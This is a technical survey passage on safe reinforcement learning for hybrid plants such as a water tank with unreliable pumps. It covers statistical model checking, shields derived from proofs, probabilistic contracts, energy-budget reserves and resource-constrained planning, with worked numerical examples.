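These PAC methods assume finitely many states. For a tank, an engineer would first have to divide the continuous level into cells and add the resulting error to the intervals, which widens them. The methods also have to store the observed transitions, while plain SMC needs almost no memory. For a hybrid plant, a learned policy with a one-sided bound is therefore much easier to obtain. However, the engineer could use the upper limit to judge whether further training is worthwhile. At 97% with an upper limit of 97.5%, there is little left to gain.

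### Measuring confidence during training

SMC can also guide the learner while it trains. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) use a Bayesian version, which starts with a uniform distribution over the possible values of p and updates it after each run. After s runs that satisfied the safety requirement and v that violated it, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, v + 1). The confidence c that p is at least the required value is the share of this distribution above that value.

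For a required probability of 0.85 and a required confidence of 98%, 24 satisfying runs in a row are enough, because 1 − 0.85²⁵ is about 0.983. The learner uses c to balance performance against safety with the weight

λ = max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02.

The learner improves the reward with weight λ and reduces safety violations with weight 1 − λ. Below 98% confidence, it optimises only for safety, and at 99% it weights the two equally. Its actions are unrestricted, so it can violate the requirement during training, unlike a learner that can choose only actions proved safe.

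Belzner and Wirsing tested this on two simple simulated tasks. Each policy was a neural network with 32 hidden units. At every training step, the learner made 20 slightly altered copies of the network, ran each once, and moved the network's parameters towards those of the copies that performed better.

| | Particle Dance | Obstacle Run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow a randomly moving particle closely without getting too close | Cross a 5 × 5 grid quickly without hitting a moving obstacle |
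| Required probability | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Required confidence | 98% | 98% |
| Training runs | 60,000 | 20,000 |

A run counted as satisfactory if it stayed within a limit of either one or four collisions. Training paused after every 1,000 runs so that the current policy could be tested on up to 1,000 separate runs.

In Particle Dance, the share of satisfactory runs settled just above the required level, so the learner used most of its allowed risk to stay close to the particle. Some policies late in training still failed the separate test. In Obstacle Run, the learner exceeded the requirement easily, because a short route is both fast and safe.

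They also compared the method on Particle Dance with a learner that set λ from the observed share of satisfactory runs and ignored confidence. That learner was safer than necessary and earned less reward. This comparison does not isolate the value of measuring confidence, because the simpler learner would be more cautious even if it knew p exactly. With thousands of runs and a steady share of 0.87, the Bayesian λ is close to 1, while the simpler formula gives (0.87 − 0.85)/0.15, or about 0.13.

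Belzner and Wirsing point out that the confidence during training is only a rough guide, because the policy changes while the counts accumulate. In Obstacle Run, bad early policies kept the confidence too low for some time. The separate tests avoid this problem because the policy stays fixed.

But those tests stop as soon as the confidence reaches 98%, and the Bayesian calculation does not guarantee a 2% error rate for every p. Suppose the true probability is 0.84, just below the required 0.85. The test has a 1.5% chance of wrongly accepting the policy after 24 runs. By the 36th run, the total chance of wrongly accepting it has risen to 2.4%, and the test may continue. A Bayesian confidence of 98% holds on average over the values considered plausible at the start, which is weaker than the soundness that Budde and colleagues require. For a final safety figure, an engineer can fix the policy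 and the number of runs in advance and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval.

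## Using the proof as a shield while learning from simulation

A learner that must measure its own safety, like Belzner and Wirsing's, makes unsafe choices before it has the counts to avoid them. If engineers first prove which choices are safe, the learner can use all its training to improve performance. Two studies from Münster do this for a water supply with unreliable pumps. *Towards Safe and Resilient Hybrid Systems in the Presence of Learning* (Adelt, Herber and colleagues, 2022) combines deductive proof with quantitative analysis and applies them to a water distribution system that must withstand pump failures. *Shielded Learning for Resilience and Performance Based on Statistical Model Checking* (Adelt, Bruch and colleagues, 2023) presents a Simulink case study that models failures and repairs.

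### From random failures to a learned schedule

The Simulink study by Adelt and colleagues combines the two kinds of evidence in six steps:

1. The engineer adds failures and repairs to the Simulink model.
2. For the proof, a hybrid contract replaces this failure model. It allows everything the failure model can do but attaches no probabilities.
3. The engineer proves that the system stays safe even in the worst case that the contract allows.
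4. The proved conditions on the learner's actions become a shield.
5. The learner trains on the model with random failures and can take only actions that the shield permits.
6. Statistical model checking provides a statistical guarantee for the performance of the learned schedule.

The proof in the third step builds on the group's 2021 work. In *Formal Verification of Intelligent Hybrid Systems that are Modeled with Simulink*, Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber point out that industrial projects often lack the formal description a proof needs, and that a learner's trial and error is hard to describe formally. The translation into dL and the hybrid contract solve these two problems.

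The engineer therefore works with two versions of one plant. For the MathWorks tank, they would differ as follows:

| Part | In the proof | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | Possible at any moment | Occurs after a random time |
| Repair | Takes any length of time, or never happens | Takes a random time |
| Demand | Anything from zero to the supply limit | Varies randomly around the daily profile |
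| Controller | Makes any choice that the contract permits | Follows the learner's policy behind the shield |
| Result | The level stays within its limits in every run | An estimated probability or average, with an error and a confidence |

In the Münster work, the learner controls the inflow and the largest supply that consumers can draw, and must optimise the supply with a given energy budget. It learned to reduce the inflow when demand was low, for example by switching off pumps, and to lower the supply limit when pump failures required it.

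Only part of this behaviour has to be learned. A threshold contract already forces the controller to lower the supply limit when the tank runs low after a failure. But the contract has no term for energy, so the learner has to discover when pumping is worthwhile.

How much the learner can gain depends on the plant. Suppose the MathWorks tank is limited to 100 pump-steps a day, where a pump-step is one pump running for 12 minutes. Running one pump at a time delivers 3,280 m³, or 88% of the mean daily demand. Running all three together delivers about 2,290 m³, or 62%, for the same number of pump-steps. The best schedule runs one pump at a time whenever possible and adds the others only when a single pump can't keep the tank from running low.

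If the energy runs out before midnight, the pumps stop. The safety proof already covers this case, because a pump without energy affects the water level exactly as a failed pump does. The town may lose supply, but the tank doesn't run dry.

#### A learner for the MathWorks tank

The following example of such a learner uses a table of values, as in *Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems*. The numbers are illustrative.

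| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| State | Water level in 14 bands, hour of the day, number of working pumps (0 to 3), remaining energy in 10 bands |
| Size of the table | 13,440 cells with 24 actions each |
| Actions | 0 to 3 pumps, combined with a supply limit of 0, 50, 100, 200, 300 or 475 m³/h |
| Permitted actions | Those that satisfy the failure contract F at the current level |
| Reward | Cubic metres supplied during the step |
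| Length of a run | One day |

The shield changes one detail of the Q-learning update from the previous section by restricting the maximum over the next state's actions b to those the shield permits there. If the maximum covered all 24 actions, the learner would overestimate states where the shield blocks the action with the highest estimated value.

The shield also needs more precise information than the learner, because it must check F at the exact level. With decisions every 12 minutes, a shield that used the middle of the band from 1.0 to 1.5 m would allow a supply of 50 m³/h, which F permits at 1.25 m. If the real level is 1.05 m, F permits only 10 m³/h, and drawing 50 m³/h when the pumps fail lowers the level to 0.80 m before the next decision. A shield given only the band has to assume the level is at the lower end, where F permits no supply.

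### Why the proof covers every training run

The proof concerns a program without probabilities, while the learner trains on a model with random failures. The guarantee carries over if every run of the random model behind the shield is also a run of the proved program:

runs of the random model behind the shield ⊆ runs of the proved program ⊆ safe runs.

The proof establishes the right-hand inclusion. The engineer has to establish the left-hand one by comparing the two models, and small differences matter. In the simplest failure program, the pumps deliver either the whole inflow or nothing, and they do so for a complete control period. If one of three pumps stops five minutes after a decision, the inflow drops from 344 to 279 m³/h in the middle of a period. That program has no such run. A more general one does:

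```
( ( (?(c ≥ T);  i := *;  s := *;  ?F(h, i, s);  c := 0)  ∪  ?(c < T) );
  q := *;  ?(0 ≤ q ≤ i);
  d := *;  ?(0 ≤ d ≤ s);
  {h' = (q − d)/40, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
)*
```

Here the loop can start a new pass at any moment, with a new actual inflow q and a new demand d, while the controller still decides only every T hours. The invariant again includes the remaining time r = T − c:

1 ≤ h ≤ 7, h − s · r/40 ≥ 1 and h + i · r/40 ≤ 7.

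To compare the models, the engineer ignores everything in the simulation that the program lacks, such as the age of each pump, the hour of the day and the contents of the learner's table. What remains is the level h, the settings i and s, and the clock c. Two checks are then enough. The simulation must start in a state where the program can start, and the program must be able to imitate every possible step of the simulation:

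- When the learner chooses i and s, the shield has checked F, so the program can make the same choice.
- When a pump fails or returns, the inflow changes to another value between 0 and i, and the program can choose that value for q.
- When demand changes, it stays between 0 and s because of the outlet valve, so the program can choose the same d.
- While the water flows, both models use the same differential equation.

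By induction over the steps, the program can imitate the whole run. The level in that run therefore stays between 1 and 7 m.

The learner appears in just one of these checks, which uses only the fact that its choice satisfies F. The probability of leaving the limits in the simulated model is therefore exactly zero for every policy, from the first training run on. It is also zero for every failure rate, because the program allows failures at any time.

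The left-hand inclusion must not be reversed. Suppose the proof assumes that at most one of the three pumps is out of order at any time, which permits a larger supply. In the simulation, each pump works for 1,000 hours on average and then needs 8 hours of repair. Each is therefore out of order 0.8% of the time and, if the pumps fail independently, two or more are out together for about 1.6 hours a year. During those hours the simulation does things that the program cannot, so the proof doesn't cover it. The level may still be safe, but only the simulation can give evidence of that.

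Training behind the shield also tests the comparison. If the level leaves its limits in even one simulated run, the program, the simulator or the shield must contain a mistake. If 18,445 runs all stay within the limits, there could still be a mistake, but we can say with 95% confidence that it causes a violation in fewer than about one run in 6,100.

The proof's caution about pump failures reduces supply, and the learner can't recover that loss even if it finds that pumps rarely fail. An engineer can measure the loss by training a second learner under the weaker contract C, which assumes working pumps, and comparing the supply the two learners achieve. The second learner is trained in the simulator, so no real tank is at risk.

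### Where the inclusion can fail

The proof assumes upper and lower limits, but many common probability distributions have no such limits. The MathWorks demand varies by at most 25 m³/h around its mean. If an engineer replaces this variation with a normal distribution of the same standard deviation, about 14.4 m³/h, then about 2.6% of the simulated demands are negative in the quiet hours after midnight, when mean demand is 28 m³/h. Negative demand means that water flows from the town into the tank, which the proved program does not allow, and a nearly full tank could overflow. The engineer can prevent this by setting negative values to zero.

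High demand is not a problem as long as the outlet valve enforces the supply limit. Without a valve, the proof needs an upper bound on demand. If the engineer chose 475 m³/h, demand drawn from the normal distribution would exceed that bound in about 4% of the steps at the morning peak.

For sensor errors, no valve can enforce the limit. Suppose the shield subtracts 0.1 m from every reading before it checks the lower limit, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. Now and then the sensor will read more than 0.1 m too high. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic:

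Pr(level falls below 1 m) ≤ Pr(some reading is more than 0.1 m too high).

This inequality holds because every run without such a reading is still a run of the proved program. With 120 readings a day, the right-hand side is at most about 5% per day. With a standard deviation of 0.02 m, it falls to at most about 1.3% per year. The true risk is lower, since an excessive reading does harm only when the tank is nearly empty and consumers draw almost all they are allowed. The calculation requires no simulation, but it depends on the assumed distribution of the errors.

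Differences between the simulator and the program can also break the inclusion. For example, the Simulink model of the heating controller in the previous section and its translation differed on one event.

Even if the translation is correct, rounding and time steps can still cause violations. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of one minute, and because of rounding the controller sometimes acts after 13 minutes instead of 12. At 1.5 m, F permits a supply of 100 m³/h, which lowers the level to exactly 1 m in 12 minutes if all pumps fail. After 13 minutes the level is 0.96 m, which is a violation. The engineer can avoid this by proving the system for T = 13 minutes, which reduces the permitted supply at 1.5 m to 92 m³/h.

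A shield can also reach a state in which it permits no action. The proof does not cover what happens next, but a simulator or a real controller has to continue. Between 1 and 7 m, F always permits i = 0 and s = 0, but this helps only if the learner can choose those values. If someone removes the supply limit of 0 from the set-up above because a town should never be without water, the smallest remaining limit is 50 m³/h, and no action on the list satisfies F below 1.25 m.

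Rounding can produce the same situation by leaving the level at 0.9999 m. F then forbids even a supply of zero, so the list of allowed actions is empty. A program that looks for the best action in an empty list may crash or return whatever action comes first. It is safer to give the shield a fixed fallback, such as closing the outlet and stopping the pumps, and to include that fallback in the proved program. Once the level is below 1 m, the safety claim has failed, but closing the outlet is still the right response.

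### The performance estimate

The performance estimate applies to one learned policy together with its shield, since the shield may change what the controller does. The safety proof covers every policy that the shield admits, so it remains valid if the controller keeps learning after installation, but the estimate no longer applies after the first change to the table.

The estimate also depends on the assumed failure and repair times. A pump that works for 1,000 hours on average between failures and takes 8 hours to repair is out of order for about 70 hours a year. If repairs take 24 hours because spare parts come from abroad, it is out of order for about 205 hours. The longer repair time changes the estimated supply but not the safety proof. If the assumed repair time is wrong, more simulation runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

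A learner can make modelling errors worse, because it searches for whatever scores well in the simulation. If the model gives pumps a fixed failure rate, switching them on and off every 12 minutes doesn't make them fail more often in the simulation, but it may wear out a real pump faster. The policy with the best estimate could then be the one that benefits most from the model's omission of this wear. An engineer can repeat the estimate with several failure rates and repair times, but this only detects the kinds of error she has thought of.

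In this arrangement, a statistical error can't make the plant unsafe, because the estimates come after the shield and don't influence it. Some shields use estimates to decide what to permit, so an unlucky sample can lead them to allow a dangerous action. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes sound and efficient statistical inference as a challenge that comes with its framework's flexibility.

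#### Choosing among several policies

Engineers usually train a learner several times and keep the best result. Suppose 20 policies each give full service on exactly 95% of days, and the engineer tests each on 1,000 simulated days. The best test result will be about 96.3% on average, purely by chance. Reporting this figure with the confidence interval for a single policy would overstate how often the chosen policy gives full service.

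The usual correction is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the individual probabilities. For k policies, the chance that any estimate is off by ε or more is at most k · 2e^(−2nε²). Keeping this at or below δ requires

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

The table gives the number of runs for each policy, for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

| Policies compared | Runs for each policy |
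|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 |
| 5 | 26,492 |
| 20 | 33,424 |
| 100 | 41,471 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 |

With 33,424 runs per policy, all 20 estimates are within 0.01 of the true values at the stated confidence, so the winning policy's estimate is too. The union bound does not require the estimates to be independent, so the engineer can test all 20 policies on the same simulated failures and demands, which also makes the comparison fairer.

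The total is still 668,480 runs. It falls to 38,445 if each policy gets 1,000 runs and the one that performs best then gets 18,445 fresh runs. The final interval needs no correction because the fresh runs were not used to choose the policy. But 1,000 runs may not be enough to identify the best policy when several perform similarly.

Both methods need a clear boundary between choosing and testing. If the engineer dislikes the final result, retrains the learner and tests again on the same runs, those runs have influenced the new policy and are no longer fresh. The formula for 20 policies applies only if all 20 were fixed before the test, so it doesn't help here either.

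The same correction applies when an engineer reports several figures for one policy. A water company might want to know both the share of days with full service and the share of failures after which full service returns within eight hours. If each estimate has 95% confidence, the confidence that both are right may be only 90%. To estimate both figures to within 0.01 with 95% confidence overall, the company needs 21,911 samples for each. Each sample for the second figure must be an independent run that contains a failure, because failures in the same run may influence one another.

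### Why proofs combine and estimates do not

A real network has many tanks, pumps and valves. Proofs let engineers analyse it part by part, so they don't have to analyse the whole network again whenever one part changes. The tank's proof relies on two guarantees: the pump station never delivers more than the controller requests, and the outlet valve never lets through more than the supply limit. Engineers can prove these guarantees separately. If they replace the valve, they only have to prove that the new one meets the same guarantee.

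This works because each guarantee holds in every run that satisfies its assumptions. If both neighbours' guarantees always hold, they hold at the same time, so the tank's proof applies. The engineer must still check that each guarantee matches the assumption that depends on it, and that the reasoning is not circular.

Probabilities can't be combined this way without more information. Suppose each of two tanks fails to supply the town on 1% of days, and the town goes without water only if both fail. If the failures are independent, this happens on one day in 10,000. If both tanks depend on the same power line and always fail together, it happens on one day in 100. Separate simulations of the two tanks give the same 1% in either case, no matter how many times the engineer runs them.

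An estimate also depends on how often each possible input occurs. Suppose one tank feeds another, and the engineer tests the second with a steady inflow. A learner at the first tank then shifts most pumping to the night, when it is cheaper. The second tank now gets most of its water at night, so the estimate from the test no longer applies. The tank's safety proof still holds as long as the new inflow stays within the assumed range.

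Errors also add up when an engineer calculates the failure probability of a fifty-component network by adding fifty separate estimates. For a total error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, each estimate may be off by at most 0.0002, and may exceed that error with a probability of at most 0.001. Under Okamoto's formula, that takes about 95 million runs per component. Clopper-Pearson intervals would need far fewer if failures are rare, but simulating the complete network takes only 18,445 runs. However, the engineer has to repeat those runs after every change to any component.

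Blohm and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to combining the two kinds of analysis. Large systems require modular reasoning, which quantitative methods typically don't support, and in 2024 there was no established way to include quantitative or statistical information in a contract.

### Contracts with probabilities

A probabilistic contract attaches a probability to a component's guarantee. For example, the guarantee might be that the probability of a valve exceeding the supply limit within 10,000 hours (about 14 months) is below 0.03, rather than that the valve never exceeds it.

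The general idea is older than the water studies. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* models a contract as a state machine. Some transitions have probabilities and represent uncertainty that the contract allows, such as limited reliability. The others are actions without probabilities, through which components communicate or make free choices. The paper defines when a component satisfies a contract, when one contract is at least as strict as another, and how to combine the contracts of components that run in parallel.

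For a system built this way, the crucial check is refinement, which means that if each component satisfies its own contract, the components together satisfy the contract of the whole system. In *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, Hampus and Nyberg use the example of a system whose probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05.

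The tank can illustrate how a proof and two probabilities could meet such a requirement. Its safety proof allows pumps to stop, but not to keep running after the controller has switched them off. It also assumes that the outlet valve works. Suppose the following contracts hold for a period of 10,000 hours:

| Component | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pump station | Delivers more than the controller requests | Below 0.02 |
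| Outlet valve | Lets through more than the supply limit | Below 0.03 |

According to the proof, the level can leave its limits only if at least one of these events occurs. By the union bound, the probability that it does so is below 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. This bound doesn't require the two events to be independent, so it holds even if the components share a power line. The proof logically connects the components to the tank, and each probability comes from a study of one component. The bound is cautious because it treats every stuck valve as if it emptied the tank.

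A learning controller makes it harder to justify the individual probabilities. Over 10,000 hours, the valve moves 50,000 times if the learner adjusts it at every decision and 10,000 times if the learner adjusts it once an hour. The valve is presumably more likely to stick in the first case, so no single probability applies to all policies. The valve's contract therefore needs an assumption that the shield can enforce, such as at most 24 movements a day, and its guarantee must hold for every policy within that limit. Simulating one learned policy can't establish this, because another permitted policy might wear out the valve faster.

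If the probabilities are estimated from tests, each estimate has a statistical confidence level. Combining two component estimates, each with 95% confidence, gives a figure with only 90% confidence. The correction is the same as for two claims about one policy.

*ScenicProver* (2025) combines proof and testing by extending Scenic, a programming language for describing random test scenarios. Engineers can use it to verify different parts of a system with different methods, from explicit proofs to tests. On two example systems with learning components, this gave a stronger result than Scenic alone could with the same testing budget. The improvement relies on assumptions, which the study describes as reasonable, so part of the evidence is assumed rather than tested. There is no case study on a real system yet.

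*Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) discusses probabilistic contracts for physical systems controlled by intelligent software. Two of the five researchers, Paula Herber and Anne Remke, also worked on both water studies. Compositional reasoning about quantitative properties is still a research aim of the University of Münster project that runs until 2029. Another aim is to develop models of uncertainty that suit both deductive proof and quantitative evaluation. With such a model, an engineer might no longer have to check by hand that the proved program can reproduce every random run.

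## Working within energy and maintenance budgets

A learner that satisfies the tank's safety contract may still use more electricity than the water company can afford. An engineer can add a resource budget as a penalty in the reward, a limit on average use, or a hard limit that the shield enforces.

### Prices, averages and hard limits

Suppose the pumps use 0.4 kWh of electricity per cubic metre and the company's energy budget is 1,000 kWh a day. Pumping the mean daily demand of 3,720 m³ would take 1,488 kWh, so the budget covers only 2,500 m³, about two thirds of demand.

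With a price λ on energy, the reward becomes

reward = water supplied (m³) − λ · energy used (kWh).

Each cubic metre earns 1 and costs 0.4λ. If the price λ is below 2.5, the best policy supplies all demand and uses 1,488 kWh. If it is above 2.5, the best policy supplies nothing. At exactly 2.5, every amount of pumping earns the same reward, so no price makes 1,000 kWh the single best choice. In a real plant, energy use would probably fall more gradually as the price rises, because some water is more valuable or cheaper to pump than the rest. The company would still have to find the right price by trial, and energy use would rise again in a hot week. A price doesn't guarantee a limit on total energy use, but it works well if the company just pays for what it uses, as when a mine shifts its pumping to hours of cheap electricity.

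A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total instead:

maximise E[water supplied] subject to E[energy used] ≤ 1,000 kWh.

A common way to learn under such a limit is to adjust the price during training. After each batch of runs, the learner sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average energy − 1,000)),

where η controls the size of the change. In the example, λ would hover around 2.5 while the policy jumped between supplying everything and supplying nothing. One optimal solution draws lots every morning. It serves all demand with a probability of 67% and pumps nothing otherwise. This policy uses 1,000 kWh on average, but it exceeds that figure on two days out of three and leaves the town without water on the third. Supplying 2,500 m³ every day is equally good under this formulation, so nothing steers the learner towards it.

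Statistical model checking can test the controller's average daily energy use after training. Daily use is at most 3,302 kWh, the amount three pumps would use running all day. Given this limit, 18,445 simulated days are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate the average to within about 33 kWh at 95% confidence. A measured average of 967 kWh or less would support the claim that the true average is at most 1,000 kWh, provided demand is like that in the simulation.

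For a hard limit, the engineer adds the remaining energy e to the state. Every pumping action reduces e, and the shield permits only actions whose assumed energy use is at most e. Daily use then stays within 1,000 kWh, whatever the demand, as long as no action uses more energy than assumed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a related method, Sauté RL, intended to make a learner almost surely safe by adding information to the state.

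The table compares the results for the tank. It assumes mean demand every day and ignores the water in the tank at the start.

| Treatment | Energy used in a day (kWh) | Average daily supply (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Price below 2.5 | 1,488 | 3,720 |
| Price above 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on the average, drawing lots | 1,488 on 67% of days, otherwise 0 | 2,500 |
| Hard limit | At most 1,000 | Up to 2,500 |

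Even with a hard limit, a learner that serves all demand from midnight onwards will use up its 1,000 kWh before the day ends. To prevent this, the shield has to keep some energy in reserve.

### Calculating the reserve

Suppose the company promises the town at least 10 m³/h, ten hours of the day remain, and the level is 1.5 m. The town needs 100 m³. The tank holds 20 m³ above its minimum, so the pumps have to supply the other 80 m³. The pumps use 0.4 kWh/m³, so the shield must keep 32 kWh in reserve.

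In general, let V = 40 · (h − 1) be the stored water above the minimum, n the number of hours left, m the promised supply and κ the energy per cubic metre. The reserve is sufficient if

e + κ · V ≥ κ · m · n.

At each decision, the shield must check that enough will remain for the hours after the next control period T. The supply limit s therefore has to satisfy

s · T ≤ e/κ + V − m · (n − T).

With 32 kWh and hourly decisions, the right-hand side is 80 + 20 − 90 = 10, so the shield allows at most the promised 10 m³/h. With 40 kWh, it allows up to 30 m³/h for that hour. The energy must also cover the pumping itself (i · T ≤ e/κ), and the water-level contract still applies.

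The proof is by induction, as it was for the level. Pumping i · T cubic metres lowers e by κ · i · T and raises κ · V by the same amount, so their sum does not change. Only consumption reduces the sum, by at most κ · s · T. Therefore, if the shield's condition holds, the reserve is still sufficient when n − T hours remain.

This calculation assumes that the pump can deliver the water in time, which in the example means averaging at least 8 m³/h. A pump delivering only 6 m³/h would leave the tank at its minimum after five hours, with 20 kWh still unused. The MathWorks pump is fast enough, but it runs in whole steps of 12 minutes and delivers 32.8 m³ in each. Pumping 80 m³ takes three steps, so the reserve has to be 39.4 kWh instead of 32 kWh.

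The figure used for energy per cubic metre must be an upper bound. If a worn pump needs 0.5 kWh/m³, 32 kWh lifts only 64 m³, enough to maintain the promised supply for 8.4 hours.

### Stored energy and stored water

The calculation also assumes that the pump doesn't fail. If it breaks down, the 32 kWh are useless until somebody repairs it. Four hours without the pump require 40 m³ of stored water above the minimum level. That is a depth of 1 m, so the level must be at least 2 m when the pump fails. At 1.5 m, the promised supply would last only two hours.

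The shield therefore needs a second condition, V ≥ m · D, where D is the longest failure the model allows or the time left in the day, whichever is shorter. In this example, meeting it takes no extra energy, and the controller only has to pump earlier. Raising the level from 1.5 to 2 m uses 8 of the 32 kWh. The remaining 24 kWh can lift 60 m³, which together with the 40 m³ in the tank still covers ten hours.

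After a four-hour failure, the tank is back at its minimum level. One MathWorks pump needs about 16 minutes to replace the 40 m³ used during the failure while the town continues to draw 10 m³/h. The failure model must guarantee at least that much pumping time between failures, or the shield must keep more water in the tank.

If the mains supply fails but the pump still works, a battery can run the pump. Water in the tank can supply the town whether the mains or the pump fails, provided it flows there by gravity.

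### When the budget and safety conflict

Suppose only 20 kWh of the energy budget remain when the water level is 1.5 m, and the outlet has no valve, so the controller cannot stop the town from drawing 10 m³/h. The remaining energy can pump 50 m³, and the tank holds another 20 m³ above the 1 m minimum. After seven hours, the controller must either exceed the budget or let the level fall below 1 m. No policy can satisfy both limits for ten hours, so a shield enforcing both would have no safe action to allow.

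An outlet valve resolves the conflict. Closing it and stopping the pumps uses no energy and keeps the level constant, which satisfies both limits in every state, but the town loses some of its supply. The company could deliver 10 m³/h for seven hours and then nothing, or 7 m³/h for all ten hours. It can decide this in advance by defining a degraded service level with m = 7.

Permission to cut supply isn't enough if the plant needs energy to stay safe. If the tank leaks 1 m³/h and is already at its minimum level, holding that level for ten hours takes 4 kWh even with the outlet closed. Pumps that keep groundwater out of a tunnel are a more serious case, because the inflow can't be shut off. In such cases, the engineer has to either reserve energy for safety before the learner can use any, or allow the controller to exceed the budget in an emergency.

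### A home battery with two uses

A battery in a house with solar panels can supply the house during a power cut. It can also help the grid by absorbing the midday peak in solar production. These two uses may conflict, since a battery already full at noon can't absorb the peak.

Suppose an 8 kWh battery is empty at nine in the morning. After supplying the house, the panels have a surplus of 2 kW until eleven, 4 kW until one o'clock and 2 kW until three.

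| | Battery takes all the surplus | Battery takes half the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow into the grid (kW) | 4 | 2 |
| Stored at eleven (kWh) | 4 | 2 |
| Stored at noon (kWh) | 8 | 4 |
| Stored at three (kWh) | 8 | 8 |

Charging at half the surplus halves the peak, and the battery is still full by three. But the house is less prepared for a power cut in the late morning, and if clouds end the surplus at noon, it starts the evening with 4 kWh stored instead of 8.

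*Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems* shares two of its three authors with a 2022 study of this trade-off. The study modelled a house with solar panels, a battery and random power cuts as a hybrid Petri net and used Q-learning to choose the percentage at which the battery charges. When solar forecasts were accurate, the learned schedules were near-optimal and served the grid without reducing resilience or the home's use of its own power. When forecasts were uncertain, the controller could still balance these goals well if it was allowed to change the percentage during the day.

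This result shows that the conflict can be small when the controller knows how much sun to expect. However, it concerns performance in a model and does not guarantee a minimum charge at every moment. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) adds such a requirement for a household with a solar panel, a grid connection and two batteries. The controller decides once a minute, and a safety layer enforces a constraint designed to let the house run for an hour if it loses its grid connection. The study compares a baseline agent, a learner trained with the safety layer, and that same learner with the one-hour safeguard switched off after training. The last case tests whether the learner keeps a reserve by itself or relies on the safety layer.

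### Reserves when actions have random outcomes

The tank's reserve can be calculated by subtraction alone because the promised supply is fixed. But the energy a vehicle needs to reach a charging point in a changing ocean current depends on chance. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues introduced a model for such problems in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (2020). In a consumption Markov decision process, each action consumes some of a resource, storage capacity is limited, and reload states restore the resource to full capacity. The controller must never run out, and it must also achieve a goal, such as visiting a target again and again.

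To avoid running out, the controller needs a minimum level of the resource in each state:

need(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + max over possible next states t of need(t) ].

The need is zero in a reload state, provided a full load is enough to continue from there. The formula takes the maximum over next states because the resource must be enough even after the worst outcome, however unlikely. A shield could use the same values and permit an action only if the current resource level is at least the amount the action consumes plus the largest need among the possible next states.

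*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a capacity of 20 units. A risky action uses 5 units and has an even chance of success. After a failed attempt, returning to a reload state uses another 5. The strategy therefore takes the risk only with at least 10 units left, and otherwise reloads first. The resource does not run out in any run, and the controller reaches the goal with probability one because the chance of repeated failure shrinks towards zero, falling below 1 in 1,000 after ten attempts. If an adversary chose the outcomes, every attempt could fail, and no strategy could guarantee reaching the goal.

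The usual alternative makes the resource level part of the state, so a model with 400 positions and 200 possible levels has about 80,000 states. A consumption model keeps the 400 states, and the strategy tracks the level with a counter, which lets the algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the model. Blahoudek and colleagues tested them on 15 planning tasks for an underwater vehicle, with grids of 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells. Their tool was faster than Storm, a leading probabilistic model checker, except on small problems. Its computing time did not grow with the vehicle's capacity.

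Reaching a goal with probability one may still take a very long time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the vehicle could use weak actions, which save energy but may let the current carry it off course, or strong ones, which always work but cost much more. The researchers simulated four strategies 10,000 times each:

| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Standard | Over 200 |
| Prefers actions more likely to lead where intended | 51.3 |
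| Same, ignoring outcomes with a probability below 0.3 where possible | 19.5 |
| Same, ignoring outcomes with a probability below 0.5 where possible | 15.0 |

The standard strategy did not reach the target within 200 steps in any run, although it satisfies the same guarantee as the others. The fastest strategy used strong actions almost exclusively, so it saved time by using more energy. The rules ignore some outcomes when choosing between actions, but the vehicle still keeps enough energy to survive those outcomes. The rules do not always find the fastest strategy, and no polynomial-time algorithm for finding it is known. Reinforcement learning could search for faster strategies while a shield preserves the energy reserve.

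The model suits a daily energy allowance better than a battery that charges gradually, because every refill has to be instant and complete. Older energy models allow gradual charging, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them.

### Maintaining three bridges on one budget

A maintenance budget that returns to its full amount at fixed intervals works in much the same way. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a neural network to maintain three simulated bridges over 20 years. They share 10 units of money in each four-year cycle, and unspent money does not carry over. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed) and starts at 7, 8 or 9. Every year, the network chooses one option for each bridge:

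| Option | Cost (units) |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Minor maintenance | 1 |
| Major maintenance | 2 |
| Replacement | 4 |

The reward for a year in which no bridge fails is 1 − cost/12. A failure ends the run. The remaining budget is part of the state, and the model excludes any combination of options that costs more than this budget. The network therefore can't overspend, but no shield requires it to save money for urgent repairs.

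After 10,000 training runs, Gross held the network fixed and used probabilistic model checking to calculate how it would perform. The probability that a bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55%, and that one reaches critical condition was 11.9%. These figures need no confidence interval, but they apply to only one trained network. Gross also cautions that the model uses artificial deterioration rates.

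At least one policy in this model has zero probability of failure, so the budget is sufficient and the failures come from how the network spends it. A shield could block every choice that might make failure unavoidable. The full model, with 156,579 states, is small enough to calculate such a shield, but its size grows exponentially with the number of bridges. Gross partly avoids this growth by checking only the 27,856 states that the trained policy can reach. Those states are enough to evaluate that policy but not to build a shield for all policies.

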